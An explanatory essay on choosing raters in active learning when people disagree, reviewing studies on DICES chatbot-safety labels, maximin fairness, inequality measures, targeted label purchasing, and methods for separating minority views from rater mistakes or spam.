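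Active learning is a way to train a classifier with fewer labels. The developer labels a small batch of items, trains the classifier on them, and uses it to decide which items to label next. Often these are the items the classifier is least certain about, since labels for them should improve it the most. The cycle repeats until the budget is spent or the classifier is accurate enough.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind this procedure: each item has one true label, the labeler makes no mistakes, and every label costs the same. If people reasonably disagree about an item, no single person can supply its true label, so the developer has to choose who labels it. Disagreement also makes the classifier's uncertainty a poor guide to which items need labels. The classifier may be uncertain about a joke because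 people are divided over it, and another label won't resolve that disagreement.

Van der Meer and colleagues call their method annotator-centric active learning. It has four steps:

1. Pick a batch of items, either at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.
2. For each item, pick one rater who is available to label it.
3. Add that rater's label to the training data.
4. Retrain the classifier and return to step 1.

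The same item can come up in several rounds with a different rater each time. Its labels accumulate, and the classifier trains on the resulting soft label. The first batch uses random raters, because some of the selection rules need a record of what people have already labelled.

### Four rules for choosing the rater

The researchers compare random choice with three deliberate rules:

- Random choice gives every available rater the same chance.
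- Label minority finds the label that is rarest in the data so far, then picks the available rater who has used it most on other items.
- Semantic diversity picks the rater whose earlier items are least like the new one. To compare texts, the program turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Raters with no earlier items go first.
- Representation diversity describes each rater by the average embedding of the items they have labelled, together with the labels they gave. It picks the rater who is least similar, on average, to the others available for that item.

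These rules rely on what people have labelled and how they labelled it. None of them uses age, gender or ethnicity, because such traits only partly predict people's opinions.

Suppose that "harmful" is the rarest label so far, and that the two raters who would call the reply harmful have used that label more often than the other eight. Random choice has a 20% chance of collecting a "harmful" label first, while label minority is certain to collect one. If "harmful" is still the rarest label when the reply comes up again, label minority collects the second one, and only "safe" labels are left.

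| Labels bought for this reply | Average target, random choice | Target, label minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The rule only changes the order in which labels arrive, so it makes no difference if the developer eventually buys all ten. It also depends on people's past labels predicting their next one well. If the third member of group B has used "harmful" most often, for example, the program will ask that person first and get the label "safe".

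### How the researchers tested the rules

Van der Meer and colleagues simulated collecting labels. They took three datasets in which several people had labelled each item, hid the labels, and revealed one each time a rule selected a rater. The last column of the table shows the average number of labels per rater.

| Dataset and task | Items | Raters | Labels | Labels per item | Labels per rater |
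|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, safety of chatbot replies | 990 | 172 | 72,103 | 72.83 | 419 |
| Moral tweets, "care" | 8,434 | 23 | 31,310 | 3.71 | 1,361 |
| Moral tweets, "loyalty" | 3,288 | 23 | 12,803 | 3.89 | 557 |
| Moral tweets, "betrayal" | 12,546 | 23 | 47,002 | 3.75 | 2,044 |
| Hate speech, three tasks | 17,282 | 7,807 | 57,980 | 3.35 | 7 |

DICES is the most useful of the three because so many people judged each item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues created it because work on chatbot safety had neglected differences between populations (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). It contains conversations in which people tried to draw unsafe replies from a chatbot. Raters from the United States and India, balanced by gender, judged whether the last reply was unsafe and could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Some replies are very mild. In an example from *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests that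 includes DICES, the chatbot tells someone they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to.

Raters marked whether each tweet contained a moral theme. For the hate speech data, they rated social media comments on five-point scales for three aspects, which the researchers call "dehumanize", "respect" and "genocide".

The classifier was TinyBERT, a language model far smaller than current chatbots. The researchers trained it on 80% of the items, used another 10% to decide which round had produced the best version, and tested that version on the remaining 10%. They repeated this with three different splits and averaged the results. For comparison, they ran ordinary active learning, which collects every available label for each chosen item, and trained a classifier on all the data at once.

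They used two kinds of score. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and compares the classifier's top answer with a label. For each possible answer, it combines how often the classifier is right when it gives that answer with how many of the true cases it finds. The other score, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* through their average, *M*:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*), where KL(*P*, *M*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*)

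It is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical and grows as they move apart.

The researchers calculated each score in three ways. The overall score compares the classifier with all the raters' labels for an item taken together. The per-rater score compares it with each rater's labels separately, then averages the results. The worst-off score averages the results for only the 10% of raters whom the classifier matches least well, about 17 people on DICES.

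### What happened on DICES

The table shows the DICES results when the program picked items at random. Lower divergence and higher F1 are better.

| Method | Overall divergence | Per-rater divergence | Worst-off divergence | Worst-off F1 | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.100 | 0.186 | 0.453 | 16.7 | 36.8% |
| Label minority | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.450 | 15.5 | 32.7% |
| Semantic diversity | 0.103 | 0.186 | 0.447 | 16.4 | 35.5% |
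| Representation diversity | 0.142 | 0.203 | 0.370 | 16.9 | 30.0% |
| Ordinary active learning | 0.112 | 0.191 | 0.425 | 13.3 | 0.1% |
| All data at once | 0.105 | 0.211 | 0.479 | 12.3 | none |

Representation diversity was the only rule that helped the worst-off raters much, reducing their divergence to 0.370, compared with 0.453 for random choice and 0.479 for training on all the data. However, overall divergence rose from 0.100 to 0.142. Label minority, the rule that most directly targets rare labels, hardly changed the worst-off raters' divergence and gave them a slightly lower F1 than random choice did.

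Even the improvement from representation diversity may not mean much, because a classifier can lower worst-off divergence just by making less confident predictions. Suppose the classifier in the ten-rater example raises the probability of "harmful" from 0.2 to 0.5. The divergence (with base-2 logarithms) falls from 0.61 to 0.31 for the two raters who said "harmful", but the average over all ten raters rises from 0.21 to 0.31, and the divergence from the actual split rises from 0 to 0.07. All three changes are in the same direction as on DICES. A classifier that gave every reply a probability of 0.5 would give the two dissenters the same divergence without learning which replies they object to.

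Two other results suggest that the classifier was hedging. Worst-off F1, which depends only on the classifier's top answer, was almost the same under representation diversity as under random choice. Worst-off divergence got worse as training went on, so a classifier can look fairest by this measure before it has learned much. Van der Meer and colleagues explain that the classifier was learning the true split of opinion and so gave dissenters' answers only their proportional share.

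The researchers also checked whether the labels collected so far reflected the real spread of opinion. They sorted conversations into low, medium and high disagreement, once using all the labels and once using only those collected so far. After 10,000 labels, the two sortings matched for 27% of conversations under random choice, 33% under label minority and 32% under representation diversity. Near the end of collection, the figures were 64%, 57% and 17%. Seeking out unusual raters reveals disagreement sooner but later exaggerates it, and representation diversity exaggerates it most.

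Random choice saved more labels than any of the deliberate rules in this comparison, so the rules explain little of the savings. The experiment's design also guaranteed a saving of at least 30%, because after an initial batch the program collected 792 labels in each of 50 rounds and then stopped, with about 70% of the training labels. Representation diversity saved only this minimum, so its best version probably came from the last round and might have improved with more labels.

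Some of the differences between rules are too small to interpret. There were only 792 training conversations, so every round included all of them, and it should not have mattered whether the program picked them at random or by uncertainty. Yet the worst-off F1 for semantic diversity was 16.4 with one method and 18.4 with the other, a larger gap than between label minority and random choice.

The score for training on all the data isn't a reliable baseline either. Ordinary active learning eventually trained on 99.9% of the same labels, but its worst-off divergence was 0.425, compared with 0.479 for training on everything. The two used different training settings, including a tenfold difference in learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the classifier). Part of representation diversity's apparent advantage over training on everything may therefore come from the settings, so random choice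 is a better comparison.

### Tweets and hate speech

When an item has only three or four labels, there are few raters to choose from. On the "care" tweets, worst-off divergence stayed between 0.243 and 0.258 across methods. Worst-off F1 varied more, from 35.1 to 42.3, and was highest when the label minority method was combined with selecting uncertain items. But the worst-off tenth of the 23 raters is only two or three people, so one unusual rater could account for much of the difference.

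Picking uncertain items also caused the problem that Gruber and colleagues describe. Early in training on the tweets, the program kept requesting labels for items that already had them, because real disagreement among raters made those items uncertain. This lowered the average rater's F1.

Every method had a worst-off F1 of 0 on the "dehumanize" task. Van der Meer and colleagues attribute this to the high disagreement in the data, but small samples are probably much of the reason. The average rater labelled only seven comments, and the test used a tenth of them, so many raters in the test would have had just one or two labels. A rater with one label scored 0 if it differed from the classifier's top answer. The worst-off score was also 0 on the "respect" task, where raters agreed more.

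Savings were large on "dehumanize", at up to 62.5% of the labels, but ordinary active learning saved 60.1% without choosing raters at all.

### How closely the method follows Rawls

Van der Meer and colleagues summarise Rawls's principle as maximising the well-being of the worst-off, whom they identify with minority raters. They apply the principle only after selection, when they measure the results for the worst-off tenth. The selection rules themselves are designed to produce a dataset in which every possible label is equally common, and they don't take into account how well the classifier serves anyone.

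Spreading labels evenly can conflict with helping the worst-off raters. On DICES, a perfectly even spread would make a third of the labels "unsure". If "unsure" were the rarest answer, label minority would favor the people who give it most often, even if the classifier already matched them well. The worst-off rater could be someone who gives each answer as often as everyone else but about different conversations, and label minority would not favor that person.

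The scores for the worst-off tenth of raters are closer to Rawls's principle. Because they average over a group, they arguably fit his group-based version of the principle better than strict maximin does. But the worst-off tenth can be different people under each method, so a better score doesn't show that the same people are better off.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. Simulations of active learning have known shortcomings, the datasets are all in English, and the scores measure how people label, not everything they think. An even spread of labels can also give too much weight to very small minorities or to mistakes. Gruber and colleagues similarly criticize the method for treating all variation in labels as genuine. Above all, the method needs a large and varied pool of raters for each item, which only DICES provided.

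Some recent projects have recruited such a pool. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports 31,980 responses to 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image. The work was spread almost evenly over 30 demographic groups, and raters from 20 to 30 of them judged each pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who gave their own preferences instead of following a rulebook. Recruiting evenly ensures that each chosen group takes part, and researchers don't have to guess who will dissent. But it doesn't ensure that the pool includes dissenters within each group, or members of groups that nobody thought to include.

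### Measuring how unequally a model serves raters

A worst-off score says nothing about how everyone else does. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, borrow measures that economists use for income and apply them to how well a model predicts each person's judgments. Three of them are easy to state in terms of accuracy:

- The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two people's accuracies, divided by twice the mean accuracy.
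- The Atkinson index, in its most extreme form, is 1 minus the lowest accuracy divided by the mean.
- The Kuznets ratio is the total accuracy of the best-served 20% divided by that of the worst-served 20%.

The Gini and Atkinson measures are 0 under perfect equality, and the Kuznets ratio is 1. The table shows all three for the ten raters. A rater's accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the model's probability and that rater's label.

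| Rule | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Gini | Atkinson | Kuznets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | infinite |
| Soft label | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 4 |
| Equal group weight | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Maximin over groups | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under majority vote, the Gini coefficient is only 0.20, although the model is completely wrong about two raters. It is low partly because it is calculated from accuracy, and it would be 0.80 if calculated from errors. The Atkinson index is at its maximum because it depends on the worst-served rater.

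Gowaikar and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of generated images in the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Among people who appeared in the training data and had more than 20 choices in the test, it predicted 65.4% of choices correctly. The Gini coefficient was 0.08, but the Atkinson index was 0.95. The Kuznets ratio rose from 2.38 to 8.13 when the researchers included people with fewer choices. Much of that apparent inequality probably comes from small samples, since the model can easily get 0% or 100% right for someone with two choices in the test.

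These are measures of equality, so a model can score well on them while serving everyone badly. In another test, 22 people in Montreal compared street scenes on qualities such as how welcoming they looked. The models predicted only 50% to 52% of their judgments correctly, but the Gini coefficient was about 0.01, close to perfect equality. Rawls would accept an inequality that helped the worst-off, even though it might raise the Gini coefficient.

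Gowaikar and colleagues also connect Rawls with the gap between the best-served and worst-served person, but that gap has the same defect. Their measure that corresponds to maximin is the largest error for any user.

A third test, on ratings of jokes, used 1,000 people who had rated all 100 jokes, so differences in the amount of data could not explain the inequality. A more elaborate way of rescaling people's ratings lowered the Kuznets ratio from about 4.8 to 2.8. But the mean error rose from 0.27 to 0.89, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served person rose from 0.76 to 2.19, so the worst-served person's error must have been at least 2.19. Rescaling changes the units, so the errors are only roughly comparable. As training continued, the average error fell while the largest error rose.

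Developers can't calculate any of these measures without knowing who gave each label. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that several well-known preference datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless and OpenAI's WebGPT, don't include that information.

A simpler measure is the gap between a model's accuracy for the quarter of raters who agreed with the majority least often and its accuracy for everyone else. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) used it in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*. With a classifier trained on majority labels, the gap was 0.14 for offensive tweets, 0.14 for irony and 0.20 for toxicity. When they instead trained a model to predict each rater's label separately, the gaps fell to 0.07, 0.12 and 0.05. They did this without collecting new labels, by keeping the ones that majority voting would have discarded.

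### Buying labels for the people a model serves worst

A selection rule that followed maximin would estimate how badly the current model serves each person or group and collect the next label from the one it serves worst. Two studies from 2026 come much closer to this than van der Meer and colleagues did. Both start with a language model's guesses at the labels and use human raters to correct them.

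In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) wanted to estimate how different age groups would rate the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of online comments. They had 1,000 human ratings for each task but let their method use only about 200. The method first collects some ratings at random and uses them to predict which groups' ratings the language model gets most wrong. It is then more likely to select people from those groups. To avoid exaggerating their views, it gives less weight to ratings that were more likely to be selected. The rules of van der Meer and colleagues have no such correction, which helps explain why they overstate disagreement.

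People aged 50 and over were the hardest group to predict with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The table compares the average errors, in percentage points, when the researchers bought human ratings at random and when they targeted their purchases.

| Age group | Politeness, random | Politeness, targeted | Offensiveness, random | Offensiveness, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 2.93 | 5.51 | 2.38 | 7.31 |
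| 35–49 | 2.49 | 4.58 | 3.57 | 5.57 |
| 50 and over | 13.63 | 11.23 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Average | 6.35 | 7.10 | 3.86 | 6.04 |

Targeting helped the oldest group on both tasks but raised the average error on both. Mehrotra and colleagues present this as a reasonable trade-off when the main concern is the group that the language model serves worst. Maximin supports this trade-off for politeness, where the largest error for any group fell from 13.63 to 11.23, but not for offensiveness, where the youngest group became the worst-off and the largest error rose from 5.64 to 7.31.

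The youngest group lost only about two of its 87 offensiveness ratings, so a shortage of ratings can't explain much of the change. The unequal weights are a more likely cause, because they let a few ratings have a large effect on the average.

A large prediction error doesn't always mean that a group needs more labels. Mehrotra and colleagues note that their method also oversamples groups whose members disagree with each other, even if it already represents them adequately. The method also doesn't always favour social minorities. Black raters supplied more of the politeness ratings under targeting than under random choice (34.3 compared with 28.8 on average), but fewer of the offensiveness ratings (6.8 compared with 9.0).

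Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply the idea to individuals and to training. They give each person *i* a score *U*ᵢ, which is 1 minus the average squared error in the labels that stand for that person's preferences. A purchased human label has no error, and the rest are a language model's guesses. Their method chooses purchases to maximise

Σ *w*ᵢ (*U*ᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

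Here *w*ᵢ is a weight the developer can raise for a chosen group, and ε is a small constant, 0.5 in the experiments. The number ρ sets how much priority badly served people get. When ρ is 1, an improvement counts the same for everyone. When it is −5, a small improvement for someone with a score of 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as for someone with a score of 0.90. Ding and colleagues prove that if ρ is negative enough, the best set of purchases is the maximin one, provided that the maximin set is unique.

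The formula separates two aims that van der Meer and colleagues combine. The weights favour a group the developer has chosen, and ρ favours whoever is currently worst served. In the experiments, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of people raised their scores by 9 to 10 percentage points when ρ was 1, but lowered the average and the scores of the worst-served tenth.

Giving priority to the worst-served people made surprisingly little difference. On one collection of simulated people, the worst-served tenth scored 77.05% before any human labels were bought. That rose to 81.81% with labels for a random 20% of the comparisons, and to 87.53% when the labels were bought where the language model was most likely to be wrong, with no priority for anyone. Across the four main collections, adding priority for the worst-served by changing ρ from 1 to −5 raised scores by only another 0.08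 to 0.29 points. The model's largest errors are often about the people it represents worst, so a method that only looks for errors already helps them a good deal.

The effect of these priorities nearly vanished after training. Ding and colleagues trained a model with DPO on labels from two of the collections and compared four settings of the weights and ρ. For people in the training data, no score differed by more than 0.13 points between settings. Choosing purchases well instead of at random raised scores by at least 0.37 points.

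Those people were personas with synthetic preferences, so the experiments don't show how well the method would serve real minorities. The method also has to estimate who is badly served before it has their labels, by comparing one language model's guesses with those of three others. If all four misjudge someone in the same way, that person will appear well served and get few human labels. Mehrotra and colleagues avoid some of this risk by using real ratings to find the errors, but they have to spend part of the budget on random raters first.

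Targeted selection also gives more of the work to the people models serve worst. Mehrotra and colleagues note that many of these people already belong to marginalised groups, and argue that researchers should tell them about the extra work and pay them fairly for it.

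## Telling a minority view from a mistake

Buying more labels from the people a model serves worst helps only if those labels reflect their views. A model will also be a poor match for raters who misread the instructions, clicked at random to finish sooner or lied, and a rule that favours the worst-off rater favours them too. How well the rule works therefore depends on how well the developer can distinguish these raters from those who hold a minority view.

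If one of the two "harmful" labels in the ten-rater example were an accident, that single mistake would have moved the target under maximin over groups from 0 to 1/2. Majority vote would label the reply safe with or without that label.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) includes a proof that training for the average preference can sacrifice a rare one, while training for the worst-served preference can't, however rare it is. This protection makes maximin attractive, but it also covers rare preferences that are mistakes.

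### Exaggerating to become the worst-off

Maximin also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose they can give the reply any score from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Everyone in group A gives it 0, and everyone in group B thinks it deserves 0.5. Maximin chooses the midpoint, 0.25. If everyone in group B reports 1 instead, the midpoint becomes 0.5, so group B gets the score it wanted and the whole error falls on group A. The same exaggeration moves the average of the ten scores less, from 0.15 to 0.30, and leaves the median at 0.

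*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that raters can gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF, a method of training chatbots by the maximin rule. In its example, two raters get a return of 1/2 each if both are honest, but one can get 3/4 by misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters can only do this deliberately if they understand the rule. Most crowdworkers are probably never told it, but activists who volunteered to rate a public model might well work it out.

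One defence against exaggerated scores is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and then take the median. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes this method as approximately strategyproof. A median resists exaggeration because moving an outlying score further out doesn't change it. In the example above, however, the median is the majority's answer, so the method would protect the data from dishonest minorities but leave honest minorities unprotected.

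### Quality control by agreement

Developers have several ways to catch bad raters, most of which measure agreement. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Most of the ten calculated how often raters agreed. Several said that high agreement doesn't make labels correct, but felt they needed it for others to accept their data. Raters can agree because they have all misunderstood the instructions in the same way.

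An agreement score counts every dissenting label as a defect. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers for *The Consensus Trap* and argue that projects reach high scores by removing the raters or labels that disagree. They say this practice rests on the "noisy sensor" fallacy, the mistake of treating people as faulty instruments that all measure the same quantity.

Another common check is to mix in test items whose answers the developer has fixed in advance. This is fair if nobody could reasonably dispute the answer. For example, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study in which raters judged how similar two chatbot replies were, and some of the pairs were identical. Anyone who called an identical pair dissimilar was not paying attention. But if the item is a borderline joke, the "right" answer is the developer's opinion, and the test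 measures whether the rater agrees with it.

OpenAI used a test of this second kind to choose raters for InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own. They set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task, and also considered a writing test and which topics or cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. A candidate who chose at random between two outputs would agree about half the time and fall below the cutoff. A careful candidate who disagreed with the researchers about only one kind of text would also fall below it if that kind made up more than a quarter of the test.

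OpenAI's researchers did not always agree either. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they made the same choice among four samples only about 60% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons between two summaries and 80% of the easiest, rising to about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. The comparison with the InstructGPT screening is rough because the tasks differed, but a 75% cutoff is well within the range of these agreement rates among the researchers who set the standard.

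Screening like this makes more sense for a developer who wants raters to apply its own judgment than for one who wants to know what the public thinks. Coyne contrasts this screening with Anthropic's RLHF work from the same year, where the researchers did not filter raters by agreement and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

Raters can also lose pay for disagreeing. For *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues spent nine months in China studying how clients' demands for accuracy affect data workers. Harvey and colleagues, citing this fieldwork, say managers often treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of raters, although widespread disagreement more likely means that the instructions are unclear or the items impossible to judge. Munir and colleagues report that the threat of non-payment leads workers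 to guess what the client wants. Their real opinions then never enter the data, so no rule for combining labels can recover them.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Statistical models can keep everyone's labels but give less weight to raters who seem unreliable, which is gentler than dismissing them. The best known is the Dawid–Skene model, from 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has fixed rates of confusing one label with another. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes the procedure. The program estimates the true labels from its current estimates of the raters' error rates, then re-estimates the error rates from those labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates change little.

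Without trusted labels, the program usually starts with the majority's. Suppose the ten raters judge 100 replies, and the majority calls 70 safe and 30 harmful. Eight raters make occasional slips and match the majority on 95 replies. The two dissenters in group B object to a kind of joke that the others accept, so they call 40 of the 70 "safe" replies harmful and match the majority on 60 of the 100.

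In a simple version of the model, each rater has one probability *p* of giving the true label, and that rater's weight is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The table adds two bad raters for comparison.

| Rater | Matches with the majority | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight | 95 of 100 | 2.94 |
| Someone who always clicks "safe" | 70 of 100 | 0.85 |
| One of the two dissenters | 60 of 100 | 0.41 |
| Someone who clicks at random | about 50 of 100 | 0 |

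Weighting reduces the two dissenters' share of the vote on a disputed joke from 20% to about 3%. If only the two dissenters and one of the other eight raters judged a joke, a majority vote would label it harmful, but the weighted vote would label it safe by 2.94 to 0.81. If the dissenters objected to 60 replies instead of 40, they would match the majority on only 40. Each would then have a weight of −0.41, so the program would count their "harmful" labels as evidence that a reply was safe.

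The person who always clicks "safe" gets twice the weight of a dissenter who read every reply. The full Dawid–Skene model corrects this by estimating error rates separately for safe and harmful replies, which shows that this person's clicks carry no information. But it also estimates that the dissenters call 57% of safe replies harmful, so it still gives their objections little weight.

MACE, a later model that is popular in language research, estimates the probability that each rater is "spamming" on an item. It assumes that a rater who isn't spamming gives the correct label, so it treats any dissenting label as spam.

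These models work well when their assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve raters, two of them adversarial. With five labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4% of the correct labels, compared with 87.3% for majority vote. Without the adversarial raters, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3–3.5 percentage points.

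Reliability models also depend on most of the errors being independent. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that if raters share a bias, majority vote in a small crowd can accumulate it instead of cancelling it out. A reliability model that starts from those majority labels would then mistake the biased raters for the reliable ones.

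### Do spam filters find spammers?

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such methods on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers by other means, such as attention checks. One was a version of DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, with 123 raters, 19 of them spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers scored every rater using MACE, a method called CrowdTruth, and average agreement, and removed the lowest-scoring raters.

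On the survey, no method at any setting classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone. On DICES, MACE and average agreement did slightly better than keeping everyone, and did best when they removed only 2% to 4% of raters. Removing more than about 5% pulled the average labels away from those of the honest raters. CrowdTruth in particular tended to remove people who disagreed.

The filters failed partly because they test for the wrong behaviour. They were good at catching simulated spammers who clicked at random, but most real spammers looked much like honest raters. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, which often matches the majority. The evidence is limited to two datasets. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22, but only these two had both several raters per question and known spammers.

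This is a serious problem for maximin. Removing 5% of the DICES raters removes six people and leaves at least 13 of the 19 spammers in the data. The worst-off tenth of the remaining raters would be about 12 people. Spammers who blend in with the honest raters won't all end up in that tenth, but a score for the worst-off could still depend heavily on people who never read the conversations.

### Hateful or merely offensive

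Another approach is to look at what raters disagree about. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) did this with HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post "hateful", "offensive" or "normal", and marked the words that justified their choice.

The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set they disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) every rater chose either "hateful" or "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues think that these raters saw the same offence but had different thresholds for calling it hateful.

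They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate predictor for each of 106 raters, averaging the predictions. Accuracy in the table means agreement with the majority label.

| Result on the test set | Majority labels | Soft labels | One predictor per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
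| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Disputed posts where the model sided with an outvoted rater | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong on a hateful/offensive split | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the labels afterwards, so developers have to change how they collect them, for example by replacing the categories with a scale of harm. The confidence results support part of this conclusion, since the model trained on majority labels assigned much higher confidence to its mistakes. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence because they measure how well each model predicts the majority vote of three people, and on a divisive post a different three might have voted the other way. A model could score badly on this measure and still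 represent outvoted raters well. The researchers acknowledge that averaging the 106 predictors also merges the views they were meant to keep separate.

Carelessness could also have produced the disagreements. To test this, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that pairs of raters had marked on the 405 posts. They measured overlap by dividing the number of words both raters marked by the number that either marked. If each marked four words and two were the same, the overlap would be 2/6, or 0.33. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3, and 58.2% had more than 0.5. Some pairs marked the same words and still chose different labels. Average overlap was about the same whether the raters agreed on the label (0.568) or not (0.586).

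This is good evidence that most of these raters had read the posts, but it doesn't rule out other mistakes. If a short post contains one slur, anyone who glances at it will mark the slur, even someone who has forgotten how the instructions define "hateful".

With only three raters per post, the rate of disagreement is weak evidence of its cause. Suppose every post had a true label and each rater missed it one time in five, picking either wrong label equally often. The raters would then disagree on 48.6% of posts, almost exactly the real figure. Only about 27% of those disputes would be purely between "hateful" and "offensive", so random mistakes of this kind don't explain the observed 42.6%. Different thresholds could explain it, but so could carelessness, because people who make mistakes often pick a neighbouring category. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026)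 treats such "adjacent" errors as a separate type.

Muhumuza and colleagues accept that a two-to-one split may be one person's misreading, and that they can't connect thresholds to culture without information about the raters. More raters per post would help separate mistakes from real disagreement. If slips were the only cause, about a fifth of the raters would dissent on every post, however many took part, but if people really were divided, some posts would split evenly and others hardly at all. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence that when people judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task researchers once considered objective, disagreement persists as more ratings come in and can't be explained by noise alone.

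### Asking again

The most direct check for slips is to show the same person the same item again later. Someone who presses the wrong one of two buttons a fifth of the time will repeat a mistaken label only a fifth of the time, while someone who meant the label will usually repeat it. Researchers rarely run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported repeat ratings.

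Recent results vary widely on how consistently raters repeat their own judgments. In the study of similar replies, raters saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order. On a five-point scale, they gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the question. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people who scored the sections of 50 research papers twice were very consistent, with a correlation of 0.89 between rounds.

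Raters in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) were much less stable. Two of them rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, including many on which raters had disagreed widely. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42. But the two raters' new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, although their first scores had been almost unrelated. Much of the original disagreement evidently did not reflect settled opinions, and a developer who had preserved it as minority opinion would have kept mostly noise.

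Showing a rater the same item twice can't establish that a stable label is sound. *From Citations to Contributions* makes this point about language models, which repeated their scores even more consistently than people did but may have been repeating the same bias. A person who always clicks "safe" would also be perfectly consistent.

### Asking why

A written reason can reveal a misunderstanding that a label doesn't show. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge three chatbot replies to each prompt as acceptable or not, and to explain each judgment briefly. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Someone who answers 1957 is thinking of the independence of Malaya, and someone who answers 1963 is thinking of the formation of Malaysia. A vote count would make the less popular answer look like an error, but a sentence of explanation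 would show that it is reasonable.

Three people judged three replies to each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two of the replies were each acceptable to a majority. Some of the apparent disagreement between raters therefore comes from asking them to choose a single winner, because two people with different favourites may be happy with both replies.

Most participants approved two or more replies for 79% of prompts, but this does not show that their judgments were thoughtful. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting replies at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. The case for taking the losing replies seriously therefore depends on the written reasons. These take time to write and read, someone has to decide which ones are valid, and a rater can now have a chatbot write them.

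### Looking for a pattern

A developer can also check whether a rater's dissents have something in common. In the earlier example, the two dissenters objected to the same 40 of the 100 replies, all jokes of one kind. That is very unlikely to happen by chance. If each had picked 40 replies at random, about 16 would have been the same. The reliability weights did not reflect this overlap because they used only the number of times each rater differed from the majority. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) turns a similar idea into a statistical test of whether a task's labels behave as if there were one shared truth or as if individuals differed in structured ways.

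Patterns in raters' behaviour can suggest that a dissenting label is a mistake. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of image labelling, predicts dissenting labels from how ambiguous the image is, who is labelling it and how active that person has been. If someone dissents mainly at the end of a long session, tiredness is a likely reason. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking raters by the time they spend on each item and by test questions with indisputable answers, because neither penalises people for their opinions.

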